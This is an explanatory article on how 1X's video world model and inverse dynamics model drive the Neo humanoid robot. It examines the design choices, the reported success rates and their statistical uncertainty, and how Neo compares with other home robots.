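The idea is older than today's video generators. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot poked objects and a model learned to estimate each poke from the change it caused. In 2022, another team trained an inverse dynamics model (IDM) on a small set of Minecraft recordings with known player actions, then used it to label the actions in a far larger collection of internet videos.

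### Why the IDM doesn't need the request

Tan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AnyPos*, express the division of labour as a formula. Let x₀ be the current image, ℓ the request, x₁ to xₖ the images that follow and a₁ to aₖ the movements between them. Then

p(a₁, …, aₖ | x₀, ℓ) = ∫ p(x₁, …, xₖ | x₀, ℓ) × p(a₁ | x₀, x₁) × … × p(aₖ | xₖ₋₁, xₖ) dx₁ … dxₖ

The first factor after the integral sign is the probability of a particular video, given the current image and the request. The video model handles that part. The remaining factors belong to the IDM, and ℓ doesn't appear in them. If Neo's forearm turns 20 degrees between two images, it turns 20 degrees whether Neo is packing the orange or throwing it away. (The integral adds up all the videos that could follow, whereas 1XWM generates one and uses that.)

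Jang and colleagues gave DreamGen's IDM no text so that it would learn only how the robot moves. They also left out the robot's joint readings. 1X likewise mentions only the two images as input. The IDM in *EVO-WAM* (2026), by contrast, also receives the instruction and the robot's starting state.

### Eight frames apart

In 1X's IDM, W is eight frames. 1X doesn't give the frame rate, but at 16 frames a second the two images would be half a second apart.

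The robot hardly moves between neighbouring frames, so comparing frames further apart can work better. In *IRIS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the gap on a set of simulated tasks. Success rates differed by only 2.9 percentage points across gaps of three, five and eight steps, but fell from 96.6% at their usual gap of five to 33.1% at a gap of one. They suggest that nearly identical images show too little motion, and that more steps give errors more chances to build up. These results support using a gap of several frames, but their simulated arm isn't Neo, so they don't show that eight is the best choice for 1X.

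A wide gap has its own drawback, because the IDM has to fill in everything that happens between the two images. At 16 frames a second, a hand scrubbing back and forth exactly twice a second would be in the same place in both images of every pair, and only some blur would indicate that it had moved.

### Flow matching

1X built the IDM from two parts. The first is Depth Anything, a network that other researchers trained to estimate how far away things are in an ordinary photograph. It turns each of the two images into a list of numbers describing what is in the image and where. The second part, the flow matching head, takes both lists and outputs the movements.

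Flow matching works much like the noise removal that produces the video, except that the result is a short series of movements. In training, the developers take the true movements a from a recording, draw random noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

aˢ = (1 − s) × a + s × ε

As before, s runs from 0 for the untouched original to 1 for pure noise. The network h receives the mixture, the value of s and the two images, and has to output the direction from the noise to the true movements. 1X hasn't published its training objective, but *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) gives one for another IDM that compares two images. In the notation used here, it is

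loss = average of ‖ h(aˢ, s, image at t, image at t + W) − (a − ε) ‖²

Suppose Neo's elbow turned by 10 degrees and the noise is −2. At s = 0.5, the mixture is 4 and the correct output is 10 − (−2) = 12. Adding half of 12 to 4 gives 10, the true value.

When Neo is working, nobody knows the true value, so the program starts from pure noise and follows the network's directions in small steps, as it does for the video. The steps must be small because the network's early outputs average over all the movements that would fit the video.

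Two images may fit several different movements, for instance when a cupboard door hides Neo's elbow. A simpler network that outputs the movements in one step, trained to minimize its average error, would tend to put the elbow halfway between the possible positions, where it may never have been. Flow matching can pick one of those positions instead. Zhang and colleagues chose a method from the same family for this reason.

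A diffusion-based design isn't always the better choice. Tan and colleagues compared ways of turning the same kind of image features into joint positions. With their one-step design, 57.1% of estimates fell within the permitted error, compared with 35.3% for a diffusion-based one. But their robot had a raised camera behind it and one on each wrist, so its arms were mostly in plain view and there was less ambiguity.

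### Why start from a depth network?

Movement towards or away from a camera is ambiguous partly because it changes the picture so little. If a hand 10 centimetres wide is 40 centimetres from a camera, it might appear 125 pixels across. Moving it 4 centimetres to the side would then shift it by 50 pixels, but moving it 4 centimetres further away would shrink it by only about 11 pixels, to 114. An IDM has to work out from that small change how far the arm should extend, or Neo's fingers will close in front of the orange.

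A network that can estimate depth must already be sensitive to such cues, so the IDM doesn't have to learn them from robot data alone. This is probably why 1X chose Depth Anything, though it doesn't explain the choice or compare the network with others. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) introduces a system called VERA, whose IDM also starts from a network trained to recover three-dimensional geometry.

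DreamGen's IDM uses SigLIP-2, an image network trained to match pictures with text. SigLIP-2's features pass into a diffusion transformer, a network used here to remove noise from the movements.

| | DreamGen's IDM | 1X's IDM |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | SigLIP-2, trained on pictures and text | Depth Anything, trained to estimate depth |
| Part that outputs movements | Diffusion transformer | Separate flow matching head |
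| Training objective | Flow matching | Flow matching |
| Usual training data | Same recordings as the video model | 400 hours, against 70 for the video model |
| Use of the movements | Training data for a policy | Commands for Neo |

Accuracy matters more for 1X because of how it uses the IDM's output (last row). Neo carries out whatever actions the IDM produces, whereas a policy trained on thousands of labelled clips can tolerate a few bad labels.

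However, Depth Anything can't correct errors in the generated video, because it estimates depth from that video. If the video model places the cup slightly too near, the IDM will recover a reach that is too short.

### Four hundred hours of anything

1X trained the IDM on 400 hours of unfiltered recordings, including random play that would make them poor examples for a policy. A policy learns to do what its training data shows, so someone has to set out the orange and the lunch box, steer Neo through the task and usually discard the failures. The IDM only has to learn which images go with which movements, and the robot can log its movements automatically. If Neo drops the orange, the recording still pairs the images with the correct arm movements. *EVO-WAM* includes failed attempts in its IDM's training data for the same reason.

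Tan and colleagues measured how much work this saves. They had a two-armed robot move its grippers to points spread evenly throughout its reach, using software to avoid collisions. Choosing joint angles at random covered the space badly and often made the arms collide. The robot recorded 610,000 pairs of images and joint positions in 10 hours without an operator. Human operators needed 16 hours over two days to record 33,000 pairs while doing tasks.

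IDMs trained on the two sets were about equally accurate on images from unfamiliar tasks, at 57.1% for the automatic data and 57.8% for the human data. The researchers then gave each IDM a real video of the robot doing a chore and had the robot repeat the movements the IDM recovered. The robot succeeded in 92.6% of attempts with the automatic data and 59.3% with the human data. The researchers credit the automatic data's even spread of arm positions, but that set was also 18 times as large, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The results also show that an IDM can often miss a strict accuracy threshold and still be useful, since only a few moments in a chore need great precision.

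An IDM trained on narrow data can fail even when the video is perfect. Zhang and colleagues trained one on 30 demonstrations of each of ten simulated tasks, then gave it real future frames instead of generated ones. The robot succeeded 76.7% of the time when objects started where they had in training, but only 19.5% when they started elsewhere. Pretraining the IDM on random movements raised the success rate for new starting positions to 56.5%. It reached 73.0% when a video model generated new frames from the robot's current view during the task.

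The benefit is larger when the data contains fewer demonstrations. In another of their experiments, random movements added 38 percentage points when the IDM had a tenth of the demonstrations, but only 2.7 points when it had them all. For Neo, this suggests that random play helps little with picking up a bag of chips and much more with ironing, for which 1X says it had no examples. The IDM doesn't need training data that shows an iron, as long as it has learned what Neo's arm looks like when it sweeps sideways. It may still do worse when the iron presses on the board, because random movements seldom produce that kind of contact.

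Researchers disagree about how often the IDM causes failures. When Jang and colleagues replayed recovered movements in a simulator, most of the faults came from the videos. But in the VERA team's failed attempts at simple tasks with a real arm, the generated videos consistently showed the task completed, and the recovered movements didn't reproduce them. 1X publishes no separate error figure for its IDM. It could get one by giving the IDM a real recording of Neo ironing and checking whether Neo can repeat the strokes from the recovered movements, as Tan and colleagues did with their robot.

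### Averaging the estimates

The pairs of images overlap, so the IDM produces several estimates for the same moment. Each estimate also depends on the random noise it started from. To get a smooth movement, 1X averages the estimates across overlapping pairs and a batch of noise values.

At the assumed 16 frames a second, a five-second clip has 80 frames. The first window compares frames 1 and 9, the second compares frames 2 and 10, and the last compares frames 72 and 80, which makes 72 windows. Each window spans eight frame-to-frame steps. The step from frame 40 to frame 41 falls inside the windows that start at frames 33 to 40, so it gets eight estimates. Steps near either end of the clip get fewer, and the first gets only one. 1X doesn't say how many noise values it uses, but with four, a step in the middle would have 32 estimates to average.

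Suppose eight windows give these estimates, in degrees, for how far Neo's wrist turns in one step: 1.8, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 2.2, 2.0, 3.6 and 2.0. The average is 2.2. Without the 3.6 it would be 2.0, so a 1.6-degree error in one estimate causes a 0.2-degree error in the movement.

Averaging works well against brief faults in the video. If the hand is distorted only in frame 40, just two windows use that frame, the one that ends there and the one that starts there, so each step has at most one bad estimate among its eight. But if the distortion lasts from frame 40 to frame 47, all eight estimates for the step from frame 40 to frame 41 rely on a distorted image, and averaging can't remove the error.

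Such faults carry over into the motor commands. *EVA* plots movements that an IDM recovered from generated videos of a robot arm. The commands were smooth where the arm looked right but swung suddenly where there were visual errors, especially for the gripper and the joint next to it.

Averaging can also introduce errors. If half the noise values put a hidden elbow on the left and half put it on the right, the average puts it in the middle, which is the mistake flow matching was meant to avoid. And if the windows give different times for the hand snapping shut, the hand closes slowly in the averaged motion.

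### What the pixels leave out

Once Neo's fingers are around the orange, squeezing harder barely changes the image. The VERA paper reports that its system can't infer force from colour images, and that its IDM becomes less accurate when few pixels move.

The IDM might still produce a usable grip if the recorded movements are target positions, but 1X doesn't specify whether they are. A robot can hold an orange by setting its fingers' target positions slightly inside the peel, so that the motors keep pressing. An IDM trained on such recordings would learn the usual squeeze for objects that look like oranges, so it would squeeze a firm orange and an overripe one equally.

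Fingers are also easy to hide. When Neo holds a cup, the cup may cover several of them, and the IDM has to estimate their positions from whatever remains visible. Hands with more joints make this harder. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* reports a test with a simple simulated finger in which IDMs that went straight from images to movements became less accurate as the researchers added joints. VERA's own IDM instead learns how a small change in each joint would shift every pixel:

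δp = J δa

Here δa is the change in the joints, δp is the shift of one pixel, and J is the table of numbers that connects them. The program measures how the pixels moved between two images and solves for the joint changes that best explain all the shifts together. In a simulation of a 16-joint hand turning a cube, this method succeeded in 70% of attempts. An IDM modelled on UniPi's used the images directly and never succeeded.

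1X's IDM also predicts movements directly from images, but it was trained on 400 hours of data, so it may not have the same problem. The more complex hands 1X introduced in July will make movements harder to recover, and the IDM, like the video model, will probably need new recordings to learn them.

The touch sensors in those hands can't help the January system's IDM, because it finishes before the fingers reach the object. *VeriTouch* (2026) avoids this problem by generating touch readings along with the video and giving both to its IDM. Zhang and colleagues instead run the IDM during the movement and give it live pictures from a camera on the robot's wrist. In 150 trials on a real arm, the robot succeeded 75.3% of the time with the wrist camera and 56.0% without it. The camera helped most when the main view didn't show the target, such as a partly hidden plate.

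### When the arm leaves the picture

Neo's camera often shows the robot's hands and forearms but not its elbows or shoulders. A humanlike arm can hold its hand in one place with the elbow raised or lowered, so the visible part doesn't always determine where the rest of the arm is.

*StableIDM* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes an IDM designed for arms that are partly outside the picture. It estimates the current joint positions from a short run of images up to the present, without a later image for comparison. A separate program first marks which pixels belong to the robot so that the IDM can ignore the background. The IDM then detects edges in four directions, because the missing part of an arm usually continues along the line of the visible part. It also fills in details from the previous image where the current one is incomplete, and uses the recent past to smooth its output.

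The researchers used 100 recordings of a two-armed robot, some for training and the rest for testing. They counted the arms as heavily cut off if they filled less than 15% of the image, a rough measure that would also include images where the arms are just far away. On those images, StableIDM got every joint and gripper within the permitted error 30.7% of the time, compared with 18.6% for the best earlier method. StableIDM's average error on them was still more than three times as large as on the other images.

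They also had a real robot repeat movements that the IDMs had recovered from real videos. Average success rose from 37.7% with the best earlier method to 47.4% with StableIDM. With generated videos, the robot grasped the object in 53.8% of attempts, up from 42.3%. Li and colleagues don't state the number of attempts, but the percentages for all four methods they compared would fit 26 attempts each. If so, the robot succeeded 14 times instead of 11, a difference that could easily be luck.

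The larger gains on recorded images are better evidence that earlier frames help. 1X's IDM receives only two frames at a time, even though the whole clip exists before the IDM starts. If Neo's elbow is visible in the first second and then leaves the picture, the IDM can't use those frames to work out where the elbow is in the third second.

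## What has Neo done with it, and how often did it work?

1X tested the video model and the IDM together on a real Neo. It filmed the robot attempting a wide range of tasks and counted its successes on eight tasks.

### The demonstrations

1X's *From Video to Action* (2026) shows each demonstration as a generated video beside a recording of Neo's real attempt. 1X says the two generally match well. It sorts the demonstrations into grasping, new behaviours, two-handed tasks and interaction with people.

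Packing a lunch box is mostly picking and placing, like the tasks in Neo's own recordings, but the object may be new. 1X says in the press release that Neo can do this "even with unfamiliar objects". The recordings may not include an orange, but the web video presumably includes many, so the model only has to combine a familiar movement with an object it learned about from that video.

The new behaviours differ more from the recordings. Opening a sliding door and operating a toilet seat both begin with a reach, like picking something up. But Neo can carry an orange along almost any path, whereas a door only moves along its track and a seat only turns on its hinge. If Neo's hand strays from the required path, it pulls against the door or loses its hold. Tabletop recordings of picking and placing contain little or nothing like this, so the video model probably learned these movements from videos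 of people. Neo's yielding arms may also help, because the track can guide a soft arm back when the planned movement is slightly off.

Ironing is new in another way, because Neo has to keep the iron against the fabric while moving it. 1X's press release includes a photo of Neo ironing a shirt and using an air fryer. The Rundown Robotics' *1X now has a world model* also mentions making toast and giving high fives, and describes the tasks Neo has learned as basic.

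For the last two groups, 1X says the abilities themselves were missing from its training dataset. In a two-handed task, one hand often has to hold something still while the other works on it, and both hands have to move at the right time. 1X selected the Neo recordings for picking and placing, which usually takes only one hand. It suggests that Neo's coordination comes from web video and human egocentric video, where people often use both hands.

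Brushing a person's hair and giving a high five also involve a person who moves independently. The video model has to generate that person's movements along with Neo's, and the real person may do something else. In a high five, the clip might show the person raising a hand in the third second. Neo will put its hand where the two are supposed to meet, but the person, who hasn't seen the clip, has to be there at the right moment.

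These demonstrations are evidence that Neo has succeeded at each task at least once, but 1X doesn't say how many attempts it filmed to get them. If Neo succeeded at a task only one time in ten, 30 attempts would still have a 96% chance of producing at least one good recording. 1X says on its research page that Neo attempts tasks "entirely autonomously", so presumably no hidden operator controlled it in the recordings.

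### What counts as a task without examples?

In its press release, 1X claims that Neo had no prior examples of these tasks. In the technical post, it says the model had no "related teleoperated demonstrations". In June, 1X wrote of "completely unseen tasks with zero-shot execution". Zero-shot means that a model does a task without first training on examples of it.

Both models still learned from robot recordings. The most plausible reading is that those recordings showed Neo reaching and grasping but never ironing.

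Outsiders can't check even this narrower claim, because 1X doesn't say what the few segments labelled "other" in the video model's Neo data contain, or which tasks are in the IDM's data. 1X had earlier built Redwood to do tasks including opening doors, so it probably had recordings of robots opening them, and some may be among the IDM's 400 hours of data. Those recordings could have made it easier for the IDM to recover the movements of an arm pulling a handle, though they couldn't have taught the video model how a door opens.

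1X's tasks also vary in novelty. Picking up an unfamiliar toy requires a familiar movement with a new object. Sliding a door requires a new movement after a familiar reach, and brushing hair adds a moving person. Some tasks resemble one another. Neo steams and irons a shirt by moving a hand-held tool across fabric, so success at both is weaker evidence of generality than success at two unrelated tasks.

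Human examples alone aren't enough. 1X found scrubbing a dish the hardest of the six tasks on which it later compared versions of the model, even though washing dishes is common and very likely appears in its web and egocentric videos.

The claim that Neo can turn any prompt into an action goes well beyond these tasks. Szkutak (2026), in *Neo humanoid maker 1X releases world model to help bots learn*, calls it "not entirely accurate", pointing out that Neo won't be able to parallel park a car just because someone asks it to. A 1X spokesperson told her that the company wasn't claiming today's robots could do a new task right after capturing video and receiving a prompt. That is hard to reconcile with the technical post, in which Neo does new tasks directly from a prompt, unless the spokesperson meant the robots customers would receive.

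### Eight tasks, thirty attempts each

For its measured test, 1X had Neo attempt each of eight tasks 30 times:

- steaming a shirt
- grabbing a bag of chips
- opening a sliding door
- ironing a shirt
- using a watering can
- scrubbing a dish
- drawing a smiley face
- pouring cereal

Only grabbing the chips was in-distribution. The system generated one video per attempt, and Neo acted on it whether it was good or bad. This makes the test stricter than one that uses the best of several videos.

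Neo never succeeded at drawing the smiley face or pouring the cereal. 1X labels both results 0 and shows the other six as bars in a chart, without giving their values in the text. It calls the success rate for scrubbing the dish "nonzero", which could mean a single success in 30 attempts, or 3%. 1X describes the success rates as stable across different kinds of action, but says some tasks that need dexterity remain difficult.

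The chart's error bars extend one standard error in each direction. The standard error is a measure of how much a result would typically vary by chance if 1X repeated the whole test. For a success rate p measured over n attempts, it is

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

If Neo succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, p would be 0.5 and the standard error would be √(0.25 / 30) = 0.091, or about 9 percentage points. The error bar would run from 41% to 59%, but a range of one standard error misses the true rate about a third of the time. A 95% confidence range would be about twice as wide, from 32% to 68%. Thirty attempts are therefore enough to tell a task that usually works from one that seldom does, but too few to tell whether Neo's success rate is 40% or 60%.

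Comparing two tasks is harder still, because chance affects both results. If Neo had opened the door 20 times and ironed the shirt 15 times, the gap would be 17 percentage points. With rates in this range, the gap would have to be about 25 points to rule out chance with the usual 95% confidence.

For the smiley face and the cereal, the formula breaks down. With p = 0, it gives a standard error of zero, as if 1X had established that Neo could never do these tasks. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be while still making 30 failures in a row believable. If the true rate is p, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

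p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

Neo failed all 30 attempts to pour cereal, which puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 10%. With a success rate of 5%, it would still fail all 30 attempts about 21% of the time.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that Neo has the same chance of success each time. They also apply only to the conditions 1X tested. 1X kept the same setting and robot for each task when it compared versions of the model, but it doesn't say whether the eight-task test used several shirts, doors or rooms. If Neo ironed one shirt on one board 30 times, the result measures how reliably it irons that shirt, and the uncertainty about other shirts is larger than any error bar in the chart.

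1X also doesn't define success for any of the tasks. It doesn't say whether a lopsided or one-eyed smiley counts, or whether Neo has poured the cereal if half of it lands on the table. The zeros suggest that 1X wasn't very lenient on those two tasks, but its standard for the others matters just as much.

### Why might drawing and pouring be so hard?

1X attributes the two zeros only to dexterity. The way the system works offers some more specific explanations.

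To draw a smiley face, Neo has to keep the pen on the paper during each stroke. If the planned movement is half a centimetre too far away, Neo draws nothing, and if it is too close, the pen jams or skids. Grabbing the bag of chips takes much less precision because the bag is large and soft, and Neo's fingers can close on it in many places. The face also has several separate marks, so Neo has to lift the pen and put it down again repeatedly. If an attempt is a single five-second clip, these movements are all short and quick. Averaging the IDM's estimates could also round off small curves or blur the moment when the pen touches the paper.

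Pouring depends on things the starting frame doesn't show, such as how full the cereal box is. The cereal may also sit still as the box tilts, then slide out all at once. A person watches for this and tips the box back, but Neo has to follow the tilt in the video even if the bowl is already overflowing.

1X doesn't describe what Neo had to do with the watering can, so the task may not have posed the same problem. The can's spout limits how fast the water comes out, and picking the can up and tilting it over a plant would be much easier than giving the plant the right amount of water.

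### Bad videos and bad movements

1X writes that the video model's predictions of success are sometimes too optimistic. A clip can end with a door open even though the real Neo, making the same movements, would leave it shut. The training videos may be the cause. People usually film and caption actions they complete, so a video captioned "a person opens a door" rarely ends with the door closed. The model can learn from this that the action in the prompt succeeds, without learning everything that has to happen first.

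1X also lists errors in depth, geometry, contact and object consistency. The depth errors that make Neo misjudge its reach come partly from training on single-camera video. In a consistency error, an object changes in a way a real one couldn't, as when Neo pulls on an air fryer's basket and the basket merges with the body of the fryer in the video. In a contact error, a brush might move with a hand that isn't holding it. 1X says its training on egocentric and Neo video greatly reduced such errors, but it doesn't publish how often each occurs.

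Watching both clips can often narrow down the cause of a failure. The generated video should come first, because if it shows the wrong action, the attempt will fail even with a perfect IDM.

| Generated video | Neo's attempt | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or impossible event | Neo makes the same motions | Video model |
| Looks correct | Neo's arm takes a visibly different path | IDM, or the controller that carries out its movements |
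| Looks correct | The hand follows the path but stops short of the object or goes past it | Depth, in either the video or the IDM |
| Looks correct | The hand arrives, but the object slips or won't move | Contact or force |

The observer should also check that nothing moved after Neo's camera captured the starting frame.

Depth errors are the hardest to trace. The generated video may have shown Neo's hand at the wrong distance from the door handle, or the IDM may have estimated that distance incorrectly. A second camera beside Neo could measure the actual distance, but the generated video has no side view to compare it with.

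The first kind of failure also occurs in other systems. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, which generates video and movements together. In one failed attempt, a robot was supposed to draw a line on a whiteboard. The generated video showed it picking up the marker with its left arm and passing it to its right, and the real robot did much the same. In another attempt, a robot was supposed to open an oven, but the video showed it picking up the bread first. The real robot did this too and got stuck at the closed oven with the bread in its gripper. Both robots followed the generated videos well, so more accurate movements wouldn't have helped.

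When the video is good, failures tend to involve contact. Bad videos accounted for 21 of the 28 failures in *Veo-Act*. Of the other seven, one happened before the robot began to interact with the object and six during the interaction. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern is what one would expect if a video shows where a hand should go better than it shows how the hand should handle something.

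*GreenWAM* (2026) adds that the usual cause of failure may depend on how familiar the scene is. It examined 20 randomly chosen failures in clean scenes and 20 in scenes with random changes. In 19 of the 20 clean-scene failures, the model's video correctly showed what the robot went on to do, including its mistake, such as never letting go of a block. In 13 of the 20 changed-scene failures, the model misinterpreted the scene. Either the video didn't match what happened, or the robot grasped the wrong object and the video showed it doing so.

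Those results don't transfer directly to Neo. *GreenWAM* treats a video that correctly predicts a mistake as a sign that the model understood the scene but chose the wrong action. In 1XWM, the action comes from the video, so a clip in which Neo never lets go of the orange is a bad video. Still, seven of 1X's eight tasks are out-of-distribution, and for such tasks the *GreenWAM* results make the generated video a good first place to look for the cause of a failure. 1X reports a success rate close to zero when Neo acts on a visibly bad video, but doesn't say how many of the 30 failed attempts at pouring cereal began with one.

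### How does Neo compare with other home robots?

In February 2026, a month after 1X's announcement, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research organization Epoch AI, assessed autonomous robots. It rated each task by the best robot of any shape, considering the robot's reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new places and objects. The scale had five levels: early research stage, significant limits in lab, validated in lab, pilot deployment and production deployment.

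None of their six household tasks got beyond the third level.

| Household task | Level in February 2026 | Closest task in 1X's test |
|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | None, though two tasks involve a shirt |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Grabbing chips |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Using a watering can |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Scrubbing a dish |
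| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | None |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | None |

1X's tasks are much smaller than these. Rivière and Denain define cleaning a kitchen as loading and starting the dishwasher, cleaning other items and putting them away, and removing debris from the cooking surfaces. Scrubbing one dish is a small part of that. For watering plants, the robot has to handle plants and pots of different shapes without soaking the leaves or furniture. Rivière and Denain write that Neo has shown it can water plants, but that the demonstration doesn't appear to be autonomous. They don't specify which demonstration they mean, so their remark may not apply to the watering can in 1X's January test.

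The best results in the assessment show far greater reliability than anything 1X has demonstrated. Physical Intelligence, which develops VLAs, reported a 95% success rate for folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Napkins are simple and uniform, but a day of continuous work is much stronger evidence of reliability than 30 short attempts.

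Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000, Neo's price. 1X's test is barely large enough to show that level of reliability. If Neo had succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task, the same calculation as before would put the lower limit on its true success rate at 90.5%. With even one failure, that limit would fall below 90%.

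1X compares better on novelty. Rivière and Denain consider the main obstacle to useful robots to be achieving transfer, which is the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. They found that most demonstrations used robots fine-tuned for a particular task in a particular setting. 1X says it had no Neo demonstrations of seven of its eight tasks, so any successes on those are of a kind that Rivière and Denain found to be rare. But they also looked for transfer to new homes, as when a Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it hadn't trained in. 1X doesn't report success rates from different homes.

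Robots can also do much harder tasks when they have examples to learn from. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of everyday challenges, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter, admits he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Robots met his challenges within months. He explains that a person first steers the robot through a task hundreds of times. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data for most of these tasks, and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average. Even a modest success rate for Neo on an untrained task would be interesting by comparison, although opening a sliding door is much easier than fitting a key into a lock.

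Broader assessments from later in the year are also cautious. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford's finding that robots still fail at about 88% of household tasks. Neo's own success rate can't be inferred from this figure, which depends heavily on the choice of tasks and robots. When 1X introduced Neo's new hands in July, *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) said that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

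## Does a better video make Neo succeed more often?

1X hypothesizes that Neo succeeds more often when the generated video is better. If so, 1X can improve the robot by improving its videos, and can measure much of that progress without running the robot. 1X supports the hypothesis with results from bad videos, an experiment with a box of tissues and a comparison of three versions of the model.

When Neo followed a visibly wrong clip, such as one that shows it lifting the whole tissue box, it succeeded close to 0% of the time, since it can only do what the video shows. A good video is therefore necessary for success, but it may not be enough.

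If bad videos almost never work, then

success rate = g × q

where g is the share of videos without a visible fault and q is how often Neo succeeds with one of those. A better video model raises g, and so does generating several videos and discarding the bad ones. But q also depends on things a viewer can't see, such as a depth error of two centimetres or a mistake by the IDM.

### The tissue experiment

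1X generated up to eight videos in parallel for the prompt "pull tissue" and had Neo follow the best one. Neo succeeded 30% of the time with a single video and 45% with eight to choose from. 1X doesn't say who chose, but it was probably a person, because 1X writes that selection "can be done manually" and leaves automatic methods for later.

It also leaves out the number of attempts. Neo made 30 attempts per task in 1X's other tests, but 45% of 30 is 13.5, so this test must have used a different number. Twenty attempts with each method would fit both results, with 6 successes for one video and 9 for the best of eight. In that case, the gap could easily be luck, because the eight-video group would lead by three or more successes about one time in five even if choosing made no difference. 1X would need about 80 attempts with each method for a 15-percentage-point gap to rule out chance with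 95% confidence.

If the gain is real, it is still small compared with what eight videos could bring. Suppose each video has an independent 30% chance of working, and the chooser always finds a working one if there is one. Neo then fails only when all eight videos are bad, so its success rate is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁸ = 0.94

or 94%, about twice what 1X measured.

One possible reason for the difference is that the eight videos tend to fail together. For example, the tissue might lie flat in half of the attempts, where no video works, while each video has a 60% chance in the other half. A single video would then work 30% of the time on average, but even a perfect chooser would reach only about 50%. *PlanDiv* (2026) describes this problem in VLAs. If one of a policy's samples approaches from the wrong direction, the others tend to do the same, and a chooser can't select a movement that isn't among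 them. In simulation, eight ordinary samples raised success on a chain of five tasks from 56.9% to at most 64.9%, while eight samples based on different plans raised it to 69.9%.

The chooser's limits could explain 1X's result just as well. Suppose a third of the videos are visibly wrong, and the chooser avoids those but can't rank the rest. Choosing then raises g from two thirds to almost 1, and success rises from 30% to q (45%). The remaining failures would come from faults that aren't visible in the video, such as fingers that close just above the tissue.

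1X could find out by having Neo carry out the actions from all eight videos from the same setup, putting the box back each time. If several attempts succeeded, a better way of choosing among the videos would help. If none did, 1X would need a video model that generates better or more varied videos, or a more accurate IDM.

*Vidar* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on a real two-armed robot. Its system also generates a video, recovers the movements with an IDM and carries them out open loop. For each attempt, the system generated three videos and OpenAI's GPT-4o chose one. The last column below shows the same ideal calculation for each result.

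| Test | Videos | Success with one video | Success with the chosen video | Ideal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo, pulling a tissue | 8 | 30% | 45% | 94% |
| Vidar, familiar tasks | 3 | 45.5% | 68.2% | 84% |
| Vidar, new tasks | 3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 70% |
| Vidar, new backgrounds | 3 | 44.4% | 55.6% | 83% |

Choosing among videos helped in all three of Vidar's tests, and on new tasks it came close to the ideal. The percentages could come from as few as 22, 15 and 9 attempts, so the differences between the rows mean little. Improvement in all three tests is still better evidence that choosing helps than the tissue experiment alone.

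### Three versions of the model

1X tested whether egocentric video and detailed captions help by comparing its full video model with one trained without egocentric video and one trained without either. People accepted or rejected each generated video of Neo based on whether it was physically plausible, completed the task and fitted Neo's body and abilities. 1X used three sets, each with 500 pairs of a starting image and a prompt.

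| Set | Contents | Effect of detailed captions | Effect of egocentric video |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Mostly picking and placing, with clutter and awkwardly placed objects | More videos accepted | No gain, or a slight loss |
| New tasks | Whisking in a bowl, pulling a tissue, picking the bigger object, two-handed tasks | More accepted | More accepted |
| Generated scenes | Picking up unfamiliar household objects, in images made by a text-to-image model | More accepted | More accepted |

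1X suggests that where it already has plenty of Neo recordings, egocentric video of people may dilute them. On the other two sets, this video seems to add something the Neo recordings lack.

Judging videos gives precise results with little effort. With 500 videos, the standard error of an acceptance rate is at most 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 9 for a success rate from 30 robot attempts. But 1X doesn't say how many people judged each video or whether they knew which version had generated it.

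1X also didn't test the fourth combination, egocentric video with its original short captions. It compared short and detailed captions only without egocentric video, and added egocentric video only with detailed captions. The results therefore don't show whether the 900 hours of egocentric video would have helped with short captions such as "wash dish". Anyone copying the method would want to know this, because writing detailed captions for so much video takes extra work.

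1X then ran each of the three versions on Neo 30 times per task across six tasks, or 540 attempts in all. The versions performed about equally well at grabbing a bag of chips, the only in-distribution task. Only the full model ever succeeded at scrubbing a dish. 1X says the other two misinterpreted the instruction. The dish result is the clearest support for the hypothesis, since a viewer could see such a mistake in the video. But the full model would need at least six successes in 30 attempts, compared with zero for the others, to rule out chance with 95% confidence, and its "nonzero" result may be fewer than six.

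Across all six tasks, 1X sees "a connection" between changes that improve the videos and success on the robot. It used the same robot and setting for every version, but the trials were not blind. Someone who knows the full model is running may place the dish a little more helpfully or count a borderline scrub as a success. A colleague could have prevented this by switching between versions in a random order without telling the person at the robot. 1X also didn't control for checkpoint selection, so some of the differences may depend on which saved copy of each version it tested.

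If the IDM stayed the same, any real difference in success between the versions must come from their videos, because nothing else passes from the video model to the robot. But people may not be able to see what caused the difference. For example, detailed captions might make the hand's distance from the dish slightly more accurate without anyone noticing. 1X could test this by having people accept or reject each of the 540 videos Neo followed, then comparing the success rates of the two groups. It hasn't published such a comparison.

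### Which kind of quality matters?

In other systems, whether a better video helps the robot depends on what "better" means. *Learning Video Generation for Robotic Manipulation with Collaborative Trajectory Control* (2025) used an IDM to turn videos from two models into movements for a simulated robot. The robot did better on eight of ten tasks with videos from the model designed to show contact between robot and object more accurately. This supports 1X's hypothesis, as long as video quality means believable contact.

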